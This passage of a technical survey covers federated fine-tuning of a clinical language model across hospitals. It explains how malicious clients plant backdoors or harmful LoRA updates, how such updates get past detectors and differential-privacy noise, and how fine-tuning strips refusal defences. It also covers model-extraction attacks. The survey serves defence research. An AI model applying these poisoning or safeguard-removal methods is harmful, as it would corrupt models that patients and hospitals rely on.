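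Repair needs only the finished model, so it works with secure aggregation. But the hospitals have to trust whoever carries it out, because a vendor that fine-tunes the model just before release could also plant a backdoor, as in the cheating-server attack described earlier. The hospitals could do the repair themselves, since they already hold the model. Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so the hospitals would need little hardware.

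Both methods can preserve usefulness, but neither always does. On Llama with 30% malicious clients, helpfulness was 0.02 to 0.30 points higher with the shadow probe than with plain averaging under the same attack. With other shares of malicious clients, it was sometimes lower, and in one setting with 40% malicious clients it was 2.97, compared with 3.28 for plain averaging. The version that checks every step lost 0.93 points in one setting. It also wrongly flagged up to 18% of honest samples, and when a hospital's weight is reduced, the model learns less from its notes. Repair keeps every hospital's contribution, but its safe examples may make the model too cautious.

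### Attackers who adapt

Neither paper tests its defence against an attack designed to defeat it. The probe seems the more vulnerable of the two because it is a fixed classifier that looks for a known pattern. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes malicious updates that imitate honest ones, and Dong and colleagues got harmful LoRA updates past three standard detectors. Nobody has shown that either attack defeats this probe, but its near-perfect detection rates apply only to clients that do not try to evade detection.

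Another group of defences alters a model before release so that later fine-tuning can't easily remove its refusals. Their results can depend heavily on how much freedom an evaluation gives the attacker. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of these defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

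One defence did keep harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model, but it lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. *INSEP* (2026) reports a similar failure after much less training. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defence it tested was within 0.07 of the undefended model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that two such defences also fail against simple attacks without fine-tuning.

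Some of the evidence is positive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defence, Patcher, against four kinds of attack by people who know how it works. Safe-FedLLM and the repair need similar tests.

These evaluations don't apply directly to the hospitals, because in them the attacker holds the weights and controls all later training. A malicious hospital controls only its own share of each update, and the honest hospitals' training may counteract some of its influence. With repair, the defender also trains last, whereas Zloczower and colleagues attribute much of the weakness they found to the attacker's freedom to keep training after the defender has finished.

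Repair is therefore more likely than the probe to work against a client that disguises its updates. It is much less certain to remove a backdoor, because the repair examples don't contain the trigger. If federated training continues after a repair, the attacker can resume the attack, so the hospitals have to test and repair the model again before using it. Neither defence can prevent a hospital from fine-tuning its own copy to remove the refusals.

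## Checking updates that must stay hidden

Krum, FedGraph and the safety probe all examine each hospital's update, but secure aggregation prevents anyone from doing so. The hospitals could resolve this conflict either by using a filter that doesn't need individual updates or by allowing someone to see them.

Rules that compare clients, such as Krum, need the individual updates. A size limit can be enforced on hidden updates, because a hospital can prove that its update is small without revealing it. Tests of the finished model also work without the individual updates, but they can't show which hospital caused a problem.

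Requiring updates to stay hidden from everyone is stricter than the hospitals need. They want to keep updates away from anyone who might reconstruct notes from them, so a program in trusted hardware could read the updates as long as nobody could read the program's memory. A hospital could also add enough noise to its update for differential privacy and then show it to the vendor. Most of the theory concerns this second option, which needs no cryptography, but the noise also makes an attacker's update harder to detect.

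### How noise hides an attacker

Suppose each hospital adds the noise from the earlier example to its own update. With 4 million parameters, the noise has a length of about 2,000, while the clipped update has a length of at most 1, so the server has to accept updates about 2,000 long. Noise from different hospitals points in unrelated directions, so any two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2} \times 2{,}000 \approx 2{,}800$ apart.

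A malicious hospital can leave out the noise and send a vector of length 2,000 in a harmful direction. This vector is also about 2,800 from every other update, so Krum, which uses only distances, can't distinguish it from them. In a plain average of five updates, it moves the model by 400 in the chosen direction, while the honest hospitals' real signal moves it by at most 0.8. The attacker can repeat the same direction every round, whereas the honest noise, though also large, changes direction each time.

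Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, analysed this problem using a standard condition under which robust rules provably work. Honest updates must not vary too much compared with the true gradient:

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d s^2}}{\lVert g \rVert} \le k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{8\,C^2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}{b^2 \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance from random batches, $d$ is the number of parameters, $g$ is the true gradient, $C$ is the largest allowed gradient and $b$ is the batch size. The noise adds $s^2$ for every parameter, so the condition is harder to meet for larger models. The constant $k$ depends on the rule. For minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together, $k$ is $(n-f)/(\sqrt{8}f)$, or about 1.4 with one attacker among five hospitals.

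Even in the best case, with $V = 0$ and a gradient of length $C$, five hospitals training 4 million parameters would each need batches of about 15,000 notes to reach an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million for just one training step. The two smallest hospitals have only 10,000 and 5,000 notes.

Guerraoui and colleagues saw the same effect in a model with only 69 parameters, trained to recognise phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. A batch size of 50 was enough for either privacy or robustness alone, but achieving both required 500.

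### What the combination must cost

The condition in that analysis is sufficient for a rule to work, but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that training will fail. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, instead proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. If $n$ clients hold $m$ records each and $f$ of the clients may be malicious, the error is at least of the order of

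$$\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f\,G^2}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The error here is the gap between the trained model and the best possible model for the honest clients' data. The terms are, in order, the cost of privacy alone, the extra cost of combining privacy with robustness, and the cost of robustness alone. $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

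With 4 million parameters and one attacker, the combined term is 4 million times smaller than the privacy term. So robustness need not make private training much worse if the server uses a suitable rule. For the median, the known upper bound has an extra factor of $d$ in the combined term, so with one attacker that term is as large as the privacy term.

Allouah and colleagues' rule compares every group of $n-f$ clients, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of suspected attackers, and averages the group whose updates vary least along their most variable direction. They describe the exponential growth in the number of groups with $f$ as a drawback, but with five hospitals and one suspected attacker there are only five groups to compare.

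More notes reduce the first two terms but not the last, which is a fifth of $G^2$ if one hospital in five may be malicious. Even without noise, the server can't fully distinguish an attacker from a children's clinic with unusual patients.

The result assumes an honest-but-curious server, a minority of malicious clients, and that each record is kept private from the server and the other clients. Allouah and colleagues proved the limit for estimating an average. They matched it with an algorithm for strongly convex problems, whose error surface has a single lowest point, a property language models don't have. The proof of the limit also requires a very small epsilon, about 0.025 for five hospitals with 20,000 notes each, though they say a slightly looser limit holds without this requirement.

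A later algorithm by Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026), provably converges without the usual assumption of bounded gradients, which fails even for simple quadratic functions. The proof also covers non-convex problems. In their bound, the combined term equals the privacy term times the square root of the share of participants who are malicious, so one attacker among five hospitals adds about 45% to the privacy term. They tested the algorithm only on small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

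### Noise that cancels between hospitals

The privacy term is large because each hospital has to add enough noise to protect itself from the server. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, reduce it with a method called CafCor, which borrows the idea of pairwise masks:

1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random seed and uses it to generate noise. One hospital adds this noise to its update and the other subtracts it.
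2. Each hospital also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which protects it if malicious hospitals give their seeds to the vendor.
3. The vendor sees every noisy update separately. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of the hospitals that contribute most to that variation.
4. It repeats this, and keeps the weighted average with the least variation along its worst direction.

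Each hospital hides its update with heavy noise, most of which cancels when the updates are averaged. If the filter drops a hospital, the noise that hospital shared with the others no longer cancels, so the error grows with the number of attackers.

When privacy covers a client's whole dataset, the error is on the order of $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. It would be $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ with a trusted server and $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ if every client added independent noise. Five hospitals with one attacker ($n=5$, $f=1$) would have about twice the error of a trusted server, compared with five times for independent noise.

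In tests with 100 clients, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing. Training with a trusted server and no attackers gave the same results, while ordinary training with independent noise barely exceeded 30%. But the network had only 431,080 parameters, and epsilon was 27.8 for the digits and 39.6 for the clothing, far too high for the formal privacy guarantee to mean much. The tests show the filter can cope with noise that cancels, but they don't show that a language model would remain useful at an epsilon of 1.

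### When privacy also limits a poisoner

The conflict largely disappears if the server is trusted. Allouah and colleagues' 2023 paper cites work showing that privacy and robustness then reinforce each other. The definition of differential privacy suggests why. Suppose training without one hospital's data would produce a model with a particular backdoor in 0.1% of runs. With client-level protection at an epsilon of 1, including that hospital's data can raise the chance to at most about 0.27%, whatever the hospital sends.

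This protection works only if someone other than the attacker enforces the clipping and adds the noise. It is also hard for a small group to use, because five hospitals would need far too much noise to hide one hospital's whole contribution. Protecting individual notes takes less noise, but it limits only the effect of individual poisoned notes. At an epsilon of 0.1 per note, the group bound for 250 poisoned notes is an epsilon of 25.

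Clipping alone takes much less computation. It prevents one hospital from dominating the average, and a hospital can prove that it has clipped its update without revealing it.

### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest client can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Jandali and colleagues say the computing and communication overhead of such techniques is a significant barrier to using them at scale.

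*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) adds these proofs to secure aggregation. Each client sends a commitment to every value in its update. A commitment hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves either that every value lies within a fixed range or that the update's length is below a limit. The server discards an update if its proof fails. Commitments can be added together, so the server can recover the sum of the updates without opening any individual commitment.

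RoFL also fixes a weakness in ordinary masking, which keeps updates private but doesn't guarantee a correct total. A malicious client can use one mask on its update and a different one in the recovery step, and so change the total as it likes. RoFL checks that the masks in the updates add up to the mask the server removes.

The limit on an update's length has to follow the length of honest updates, which usually shrink as training proceeds. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. The server learns each reported length, but a minority of clients that report false lengths can't move the median very far.

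In tests on image classifiers with 30 or 40 clients in each round, a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100 if there was no limit on update size. A suitable limit stopped this. It also kept the backdoor's success rate below 10% when one client attacked common types of image in every round.

Backdoors for rare inputs still got through, because honest clients seldom train on similar examples. An attacking client that took part in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 on photographs. Adding an artificial trigger to common images made them behave like rare ones, so the attack worked on them too.

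Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable because an attacker can rarely control a phone in every round. Hospitals take part in every round, so the attack that a size limit can't stop is the one a malicious hospital could most easily carry out. A single hospital also makes up 20% of the federation. In the digit tests, attacks on common images almost always failed when up to 6.6% of the clients in a round were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%.

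RoFL fits best with FFA-LoRA, because separate limits on $A$ and $B$ in ordinary LoRA would still allow gradient assembly poisoning.

### Checking more than size

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) can check hidden updates with any public test that can be written as additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the test, into secret shares and sends one share of each to every other client. Those clients check the proof together under the server's supervision. They then add up their shares of the updates that passed, so the server learns only the total. The system removes bad updates and continues the round, because stopping would let one attacker block training indefinitely.

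EIFFeL could check the size of LoRA's product. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the formula given earlier needs about 8.5 times as many multiplications as checking the size of $A$ and $B$. EIFFeL could in principle also run a linear probe for harmful updates, but nobody appears to have tested this. Any such test must be public, so an attacker can adjust an update until it passes. EIFFeL also assumes that honest updates pass, so a badly chosen test would exclude the children's clinic. Krum doesn't fit this design directly because it compares one client's private update with the others'.

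Five hospitals are close to the smallest group that can use EIFFeL. Under the paper's condition for correcting false shares, four hospitals can check the fifth even if one of the four is malicious, but only if none drops out. The sharing threshold would then be two, so any two colluding hospitals could reconstruct another's update.

In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' test with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, one round took 2.4 seconds for a model that recognises handwritten digits. A LoRA update is much larger; the ChatGLM update discussed earlier has 3.6 million values. The probability that a false proof passes grows with the number of multiplications. With 32-bit arithmetic, it could be as high as 0.17% for a simple size check on this update, so the hospitals would want 64-bit numbers. One share would then take 29 MB, and four shares 115 MB. With 100 clients, each client would have to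 send almost 3 GB.

RoFL's proofs grow only logarithmically with the number of values, but each value needs its own commitment. A commitment is typically 32 bytes, so the commitments for the same update take 115 MB. The table compares these estimates, which exclude the proofs.

| Method | What it establishes | What can still get through | Upload per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | Nothing about the update | Anything | 14 MB |
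| RoFL | The update is below a size limit | A small update with a backdoor | At least 115 MB |
| EIFFeL | The update passes a public test | Anything designed to pass the test | At least 115 MB |
| Filter in trusted hardware | The agreed filter ran on the real updates | Whatever the filter misses | About 7 MB |

A hospital can manage an upload of 115 MB per round, but full-model updates would be over 1,000 times larger. Computing millions of commitments and proofs may take longer than sending them. Both systems' published tests used small image models, so they don't show how long this computation would take for LoRA.

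### Trusted hardware and group sums

A trusted execution environment can run any filter, including one that compares updates from different hospitals. Comparing all ten pairs of LoRA updates takes about 40 million multiplications, which is trivial for a modern processor. The hospitals would still depend on the quality of the filter and on keeping the vendor away from the machine.

Another option is to divide clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This needs no proofs and hardly any extra communication. With 100 clients in ten groups, the server sees ten averages and can take their median. But one malicious client can spoil its group's average, so five in separate groups could spoil half the averages, whereas a median of all 100 individual updates could tolerate up to 49 malicious clients. Grouping also weakens privacy,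 because each honest client's update is averaged with nine others instead of 99.

Group sums don't work for five hospitals. In the earlier example, the honest hospitals sent values near 1 and the attacker sent 50, so a group of two might average 1.1 and a group of three 17.3. With only two values, a robust rule has no majority to rely on. Three or more groups would provide more values, but at least one group would contain a single hospital, whose update would then be visible.

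Any filter that removes hospitals also makes the remaining updates easier to reconstruct, because the sum contains fewer of them. If a filter wrongly excludes two honest hospitals out of five, the vendor sees the sum of only three updates.

### Free riders and open training networks

An update of all zeros passes a size limit. A hospital could therefore contribute nothing and still receive the shared model, which is known as free riding. Requiring a minimum size wouldn't help, because the hospital could send random numbers. Detecting a free rider requires measuring whether its update improves the model.

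Open training networks face this problem constantly because they let strangers contribute computing power, often for payment. Templar, which pretrains language models over the internet, uses a scoring system called Gauntlet. Validators check that a participant's update arrived on time and that the participant's copy of the model is synchronized with the others. They then apply the update and measure whether the model's error falls. They also compare how much the model improves on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. An honest participant's update should improve the model more on the assigned text, so this comparison helps expose participants who copied another's update or skipped the assigned work.

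Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, had to verify a different kind of work for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it released in 2025. Outside contributors used the model to generate answers, and a central process trained it on them. With each answer, the contributor sent a short record of the model's internal values, produced by a method called TOPLOC. A validator can run the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it word by word, and compare the resulting values with the record. A mismatch reveals that the contributor used a smaller model or changed the prompt.

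These checks show that someone did useful work or executed it correctly, but not that the result is safe. An update can reduce the average error and still contain a backdoor that the validators' text never triggers. Similarly, TOPLOC shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is good to train on.

Both systems also lack the privacy that hospitals need. Gauntlet's validators see individual updates and know which text each participant should have used, while TOPLOC's validators see the prompts and answers. This access is acceptable for public web text and maths problems, but for clinical notes it would expose the updates to gradient inversion or reveal the notes directly.

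The hospitals could still use Gauntlet's central test by running it in trusted hardware. A program there would apply each update to the shared model, measure the error on test notes from all five hospitals, and release only the combined update and a list of hospitals that failed. Without notes from every hospital, the program might wrongly flag a specialist hospital's useful update as a free rider's.

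## Keeping model weights secret while others adapt the model

The vendor also has its model to protect. Ordinary federated LoRA gives all five hospitals a complete copy of the pretrained model in the first round. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) point out in *Offsite-Tuning* that federated learning therefore protects the data but not the model. An employee or intruder at any hospital could copy the weights, and the vendor could not get them back.

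A watermark might help the vendor prove ownership by showing that a competitor's model came from its own, but only after the weights have leaked. To prevent the leak, the vendor has to give the hospitals less than the full model: only its answers, a compressed substitute, a few of its layers, or one piece of a model that nobody holds in full.

### Tuning a prompt without seeing the model

In black-box tuning, the weights stay with the vendor and the hospitals use the model's outputs to search for a better prompt. The prompt doesn't have to consist of words. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *FedBPT*, use a list of numbers that the model reads in front of the text, as it would read a few extra words. A fixed random matrix produces this list from only 500 adjustable numbers, and the clients search for good values as follows:

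1. The server sends each client a probability distribution over the 500 numbers, with a centre and a spread.
2. The client draws five candidates, turns each into a prompt, and measures the model's error on its own examples.
3. It shifts the distribution towards the better candidates and repeats the search, eight times in all.
4. It returns its new centre and the error it reached. The server moves the shared distribution towards the better half of the clients' results.

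Uneven data can mislead this search. When over 90% of one client's news items belonged to a single category, the client found a prompt that made the model put every item in that category. To counter this, FedBPT also tests each prompt on text with some words randomly replaced, and gives the prompt a worse score if the model still answers confidently.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent, with ten clients and uneven data. Yelp, like SST-2, contains reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG's News contains news items to classify by topic.

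| Method | Values trained | SST-2 | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 88.4 |
| FedBPT | 500 | 86.5 | 81.0 | 90.8 |
| FedP-tuning, which needs the weights | 15 million | 87.2 | 86.1 | 91.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 82.4 | 76.5 | 88.0 |

FedBPT's apparent advantage over full fine-tuning comes from a test in which the clients together had only 40 training examples per category, too few to train 355 million weights well. FedP-tuning, which trains a prompt with ordinary gradients, is a fairer comparison, and it leads FedBPT by about a point on the reviews and five points on the news. The hospitals have 100,000 notes, so full fine-tuning would probably work much better for them than it did in this test.

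Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ZooPFL*, estimate a gradient from the outputs instead. They nudge one number $z_j$ up and down by a small amount $\rho$ and compare the errors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(z + \rho e_j) - \mathcal{L}(z - \rho e_j)}{2\rho},$$

where $e_j$ is 1 at position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. (The paper prints the two errors in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign.) If the error is 0.52 after raising $z_j$ by 0.01 and 0.50 after lowering it by 0.01, the slope is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. Methods of this kind are called zeroth-order, because they use only the value of the error and never its derivative.

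Estimating a gradient takes two queries per number, so 500 numbers take 1,000 queries per note, and the 4 million parameters of the earlier LoRA example would take 8 million. ZooPFL uses fewer queries by compressing each input to a short list of numbers and estimating the gradient only for those.

FedBPT needs fewer queries, but the total is still large. In each round, every client tests 40 candidate prompts and runs each example twice per prompt, once with its original words and once with some replaced. In the review experiment, each client had about eight examples, so it needed about 640 runs per round. The smallest hospital would need 400,000 runs per round to test every prompt on all its notes, though it could use a sample.

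Later work has made black-box tuning more practical, but the same parties still see the text. *FedDTPT* (2024) searches for prompts made of real tokens, which a client could type into an ordinary text interface. *Efficient Federated Prompt Tuning for Black-box Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) presents Fed-BBPT, which averages the clients' prompt parameters and works with several black-box search methods. The paper acknowledges that Fed-BBPT was tested mainly on simple tasks.

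For the hospitals, where the notes go matters more than the number of queries. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *FedBiOT* that federated black-box methods send the client's input to the model's owner along with the prompt. The vendor would therefore receive every note in full, without having to reconstruct anything. Lu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each client runs an encrypted copy of the model on its own machines. The weights then stay secret only if something stops the client from decrypting that copy.

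### Training against a compressed stand-in

Offsite tuning keeps the notes at the hospital by sending it a weaker version of the model to train against. Xiao and colleagues proposed it for one client, and it works like this:

1. The vendor sets aside a few layers as the adapter, usually the first two and the last two.
2. It drops some of the remaining layers to make a smaller stand-in, called the emulator. If it can afford to, it also trains the emulator to imitate the layers it replaces.
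3. The client receives the adapter and the emulator, and trains only the adapter on its own data.
4. The client returns the adapter, and the vendor plugs it into the full model.

This works to the extent that training with the emulator changes the adapter in roughly the same direction as training with the full model would. For GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the emulator replaced the middle 44 layers with 16.

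The vendor wants the full model to perform well with the returned adapter, and the client's own copy, the emulator, to perform clearly worse. Otherwise the client could keep its copy and stop paying. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tries to widen that gap. It measures how much each layer matters by replacing layers with tiny networks and observing the error. The emulator keeps the more important layers and uses the tiny networks in place of some of the others. *ScaleOT* then reduces the rank of the weight matrices in the emulator's attention layers, which hurts the emulator more than it hurts the returned adapter.

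The next table gives average accuracy over eight question-answering tests for GPT2-XL. The untuned full model scored 41.9% and full fine-tuning reached 49.9%.

| Method | Copy the client keeps | Full model with returned adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Offsite-Tuning | 45.4 | 48.3 |
| ScaleOT without rank reduction | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| ScaleOT | 45.0 | 49.3 |

Offsite tuning therefore comes close to full fine-tuning on these tests, but the client's copy also beats the vendor's untuned model in every row. Full fine-tuning gained 8.0 points. A client that kept its copy from ScaleOT would have 6.6 of those points without rank reduction and 3.1 with it. The gap was wider on models of about 7 billion parameters, but neither paper compares those models with full fine-tuning.

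The loss is larger on harder tasks. FedBiOT extends offsite tuning to several clients, uses LoRA in the adapter, and retrains the emulator on public text between rounds. Wu and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-2 7B on school maths problems, with three clients and a fifth of the middle layers removed. The full model scored 15.2% with FedBiOT's adapter and 10.2% with the adapter from FedOT, an earlier federated version of offsite tuning. The untuned model scored 13.4% when its prompt included worked examples, so FedOT made it worse. Wu and colleagues give no result for ordinary federated LoRA, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost on this task by hiding the weights.

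Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a client can't rebuild the model from the emulator. In their test on OPT-6.7B, they removed layers without any further training, so the client received 22 of the 32 layers exactly as the vendor had made them. A competitor could insert ten new layers and train only those, which should take far less computing than training a whole model. Retraining or simplifying the emulator changes its layers so that they are no longer exact copies, but an emulator that imitates the model better also gives a thief a better starting point.

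The hospitals' notes are about as safe during offsite tuning as in ordinary federated learning. The vendor receives adapter updates, so gradient inversion remains possible, but the hospitals can use secure aggregation because the vendor needs only the average. The choice of layers to train may also matter, because DAGER's first check uses a gradient from the first attention layer. Xiao and colleagues include that layer in the adapter, while FedBiOT trains only the last two or four layers.

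After training, only the vendor has the better version of the model. To extract diagnoses from a new note, a hospital must either send the note to the vendor or use its weaker local copy. Wu and colleagues suggest using the local copy for sensitive text, but it scored 3.4% on the maths problems. Xiao and colleagues leave privacy during use to other methods.

Offsite tuning saves computation and memory. On GPT2-XL, offsite tuning with LoRA processed 6.5 times as many tokens per second as full fine-tuning and used 5.6 times less memory. Compared with LoRA on the full model, which the hospitals would otherwise use, it processed 3.1 times as many tokens per second and used 2.4 times less memory.

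### Splitting the model between hospital and vendor

Split learning cuts the model into consecutive blocks of layers and gives the blocks to different parties. In an arrangement that keeps the answers at the hospital, the hospital runs the first and last few layers and the vendor runs the middle:

1. The hospital passes a note through its first layers and sends the result, a list of numbers for each token, to the vendor. These lists are called activations, or "smashed data" in this literature.
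2. The vendor runs the middle layers and sends its own activations back.
3. The hospital runs the last layers, measures the error, and sends the vendor the gradient for the activations it received.
4. The vendor passes the gradient back through the middle layers and returns what remains, so that the hospital can adjust its first layers.

This hides the middle of the model without replacing it with an approximation, so splitting alone doesn't reduce accuracy. But it takes a lot of communication. At LLaMA-2 7B's hidden size of 4,096 and 16 bits per value, the four transfers total about 4.2 MB for a 128-token note. One pass over the smallest hospital's 5,000 notes would take 21 GB, compared with 14 MB for a masked LoRA update.

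Activations also reveal more than updates do, because an update combines many notes, while the vendor receives a separate activation vector for every token. If the vendor knows the hospital's layers exactly, it can recover a note from the activations of a model like Llama one token at a time, much as DAGER does, by keeping the token at each position whose activation matches the one it received.

Fine-tuning changes the hospital's layers only slightly, which *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the "not-too-far" property. The vendor can therefore use its own copy of the pretrained model to predict the labels accurately, even if the hospital never sends its tuned layers. When a model is trained to predict the next word, these labels are the training text itself.

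Other attacks don't need such a close match. An attacker can train a second network to turn activations back into text, or adjust a guess until its activations are close to the observed ones. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) combines activations with the gradients from step 3, using each to help correct the reconstruction from the other. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes clustering the activations as a simpler way to guess labels.

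A malicious vendor can also make the hospital's layers leak data. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes feature-space hijacking, in which the vendor's server sends back gradients that train those layers to produce activations the server can already decode.

Secure aggregation can't help here, because the vendor has to process each note's activations separately. The hospital can add noise to the activations, as one published system does, but the remaining layers then have to process the noisy version. Keeping more layers at the hospital should make the activations harder to invert, but it also gives away more of the vendor's model.

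### Training a model that nobody holds in full

In sharded training, the model has no single owner. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes activations to the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a version designed for large groups of strangers who pool computing power and want to share the income from the model. Anyone who assembled the full weights could use the model without paying the others.

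The obvious attack is to leave and rejoin under new names until one has held every stage. Long and colleagues prevent this by changing the stages over time in ways that cancel out. If one stage ends with a weight matrix $V$ and the next begins with $U$, the participants pick a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace

$$V \leftarrow V\,T, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U .$$

The product $VU$ and the model's behaviour stay the same. They then discard $T$ and repeat the step with a new $T$ at regular intervals.

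Suppose two stages multiply their input by 6 and 4, for a product of 24. A change with $T = 2$ makes the factors 12 and 2, and a second such change makes them 24 and 1, so the product stays 24. But an attacker who copied the first stage before either change and the second stage after both has factors of 6 and 1, whose product is 6 rather than 24.

A participant knows the latest $T$ at its own boundary and could use it to undo one change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes. Transformer layers add protection because their shortcut connections tie each stage to the changes on both sides. Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines in a network with 8 stages and 10 copies of each. By the paper's approximate formulas, the attacker would probably collect all the stages within about 100 time steps if the weights never changed. With the changes, its chance of getting a compatible set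 is less than one in ten billion.

In tests, changing the weights had little effect on model performance or training time. Ten thousand changes to the weights left the predictions of two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, practically unchanged at 32-bit precision. Changing the weights every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time, and three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost exactly the same error with the changes as without them. These tests were simulations on a single machine, and the design assumes that most participants are honest.

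Long and colleagues also tested an attacker who has every stage, but from different times. The Llama 3.2 1B assembled from these stages performed about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it to a fixed level of performance took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch. They did not test how much computing it would take to recover all of the original model's ability. An attacker can work faster if the same text passes through the network at both times, by comparing the activations and solving for the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent.

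The design doesn't suit the hospitals. It protects the weights but not the training data, so a hospital's notes would pass through other participants' machines as text or activations. Five hospitals are also far too few for the probabilities above to apply. Nobody can inspect the complete weights for a backdoor or other unsafe behaviour, a drawback that Long and colleagues acknowledge.

### Copying a model through its answers

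A client that never sees the model's weights can still copy its behavior by sending it many inputs, recording the answers, and training its own model on the pairs. Long and colleagues trace such attacks from simple prediction services in 2016 to language models and translation systems in 2020. A hospital that cares only about clinical notes could copy just that part of the model's behavior by having the vendor's model label its notes and fine-tuning an open model such as Llama on the results.

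Detailed outputs, such as the token scores that ZooPFL requires, reveal more about a model's weights. Long and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others (2024) that recovered the last layer of commercial language models with a limited number of queries. That layer multiplies a list of $d$ numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The score lists span at most $d$ dimensions, however many the attacker collects. From them, the attacker can work out the hidden size, $d$, and the layer's matrix up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix.

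The usual precautions against model theft are to limit the number of queries and return only text. Both conflict with black-box tuning, in which an honest client may need to run the model hundreds of thousands of times per round and must measure small changes in the error. A vendor could hardly tell such a client from a thief by the number of queries. The other designs are open to the same attack once the finished model answers questions.

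### What secrecy costs the hospitals

The table compares the designs with ordinary federated LoRA. Most ways of hiding the weights move the computation to the vendor, so the vendor must receive the notes in some form.

| Design | What a hospital receives | What others see of its notes in training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated LoRA | All the weights | Updates, or only their sum | The vendor loses control of the model |
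| Black-box tuning | Answers or scores | The notes themselves | Very many queries |
| Offsite tuning | A few layers and a stand-in | Adapter updates, or only their sum | The full-quality model stays with the vendor |
| Split learning | The first and last layers | Activations for every token | Heavy traffic, and text that the vendor can often recover |
| Sharded training | One stage | Text or activations | Needs many participants |

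Offsite tuning is the exception during training, and of these designs it suits the hospitals best. It only postpones the choice, though, because the hospitals must send their notes to the vendor once the model is in use. They could avoid that by running the full model in trusted hardware on their own premises, with weights that only the approved program can decrypt. The physical attacks on such hardware would then threaten the vendor instead of the hospitals.

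Companies with valuable models have begun to face this choice. In September 2025 the drug maker Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives selected biotechnology companies access to its drug-discovery models. Lilly says the research data behind them cost over $1 billion. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the partners run the models on their own infrastructure and return only updates, using a platform from Rhino Federated Computing. *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners* (DCAT Value Chain Insights) adds that a third party hosts the platform and that partners contribute training data in return for access.

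This arrangement keeps the partners' raw data away from Lilly. But running a model on a partner's machines keeps its weights secret only if the software or hardware there prevents copying. Tamarind Bio, the technology supplier for a later version, TuneLab2.0, says it runs the models for each member in a private tenancy, a part of a cloud service reserved for one customer. Secrecy then depends on who administers the tenancy, because a member with full control could copy the weights and an operator with full control could read the member's queries.

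## Proving ownership of a model and tracing leaks

Ordinary federated LoRA gives every hospital the full weights, and designs meant to hide the weights can fail. Suppose a competitor starts selling a clinical model that looks like a copy of the hospitals' shared one. The vendor and the hospitals could make three claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
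|---|---|---|
| This model is a copy of ours | The vendor, or the consortium as a whole | One mark, the same in every copy |
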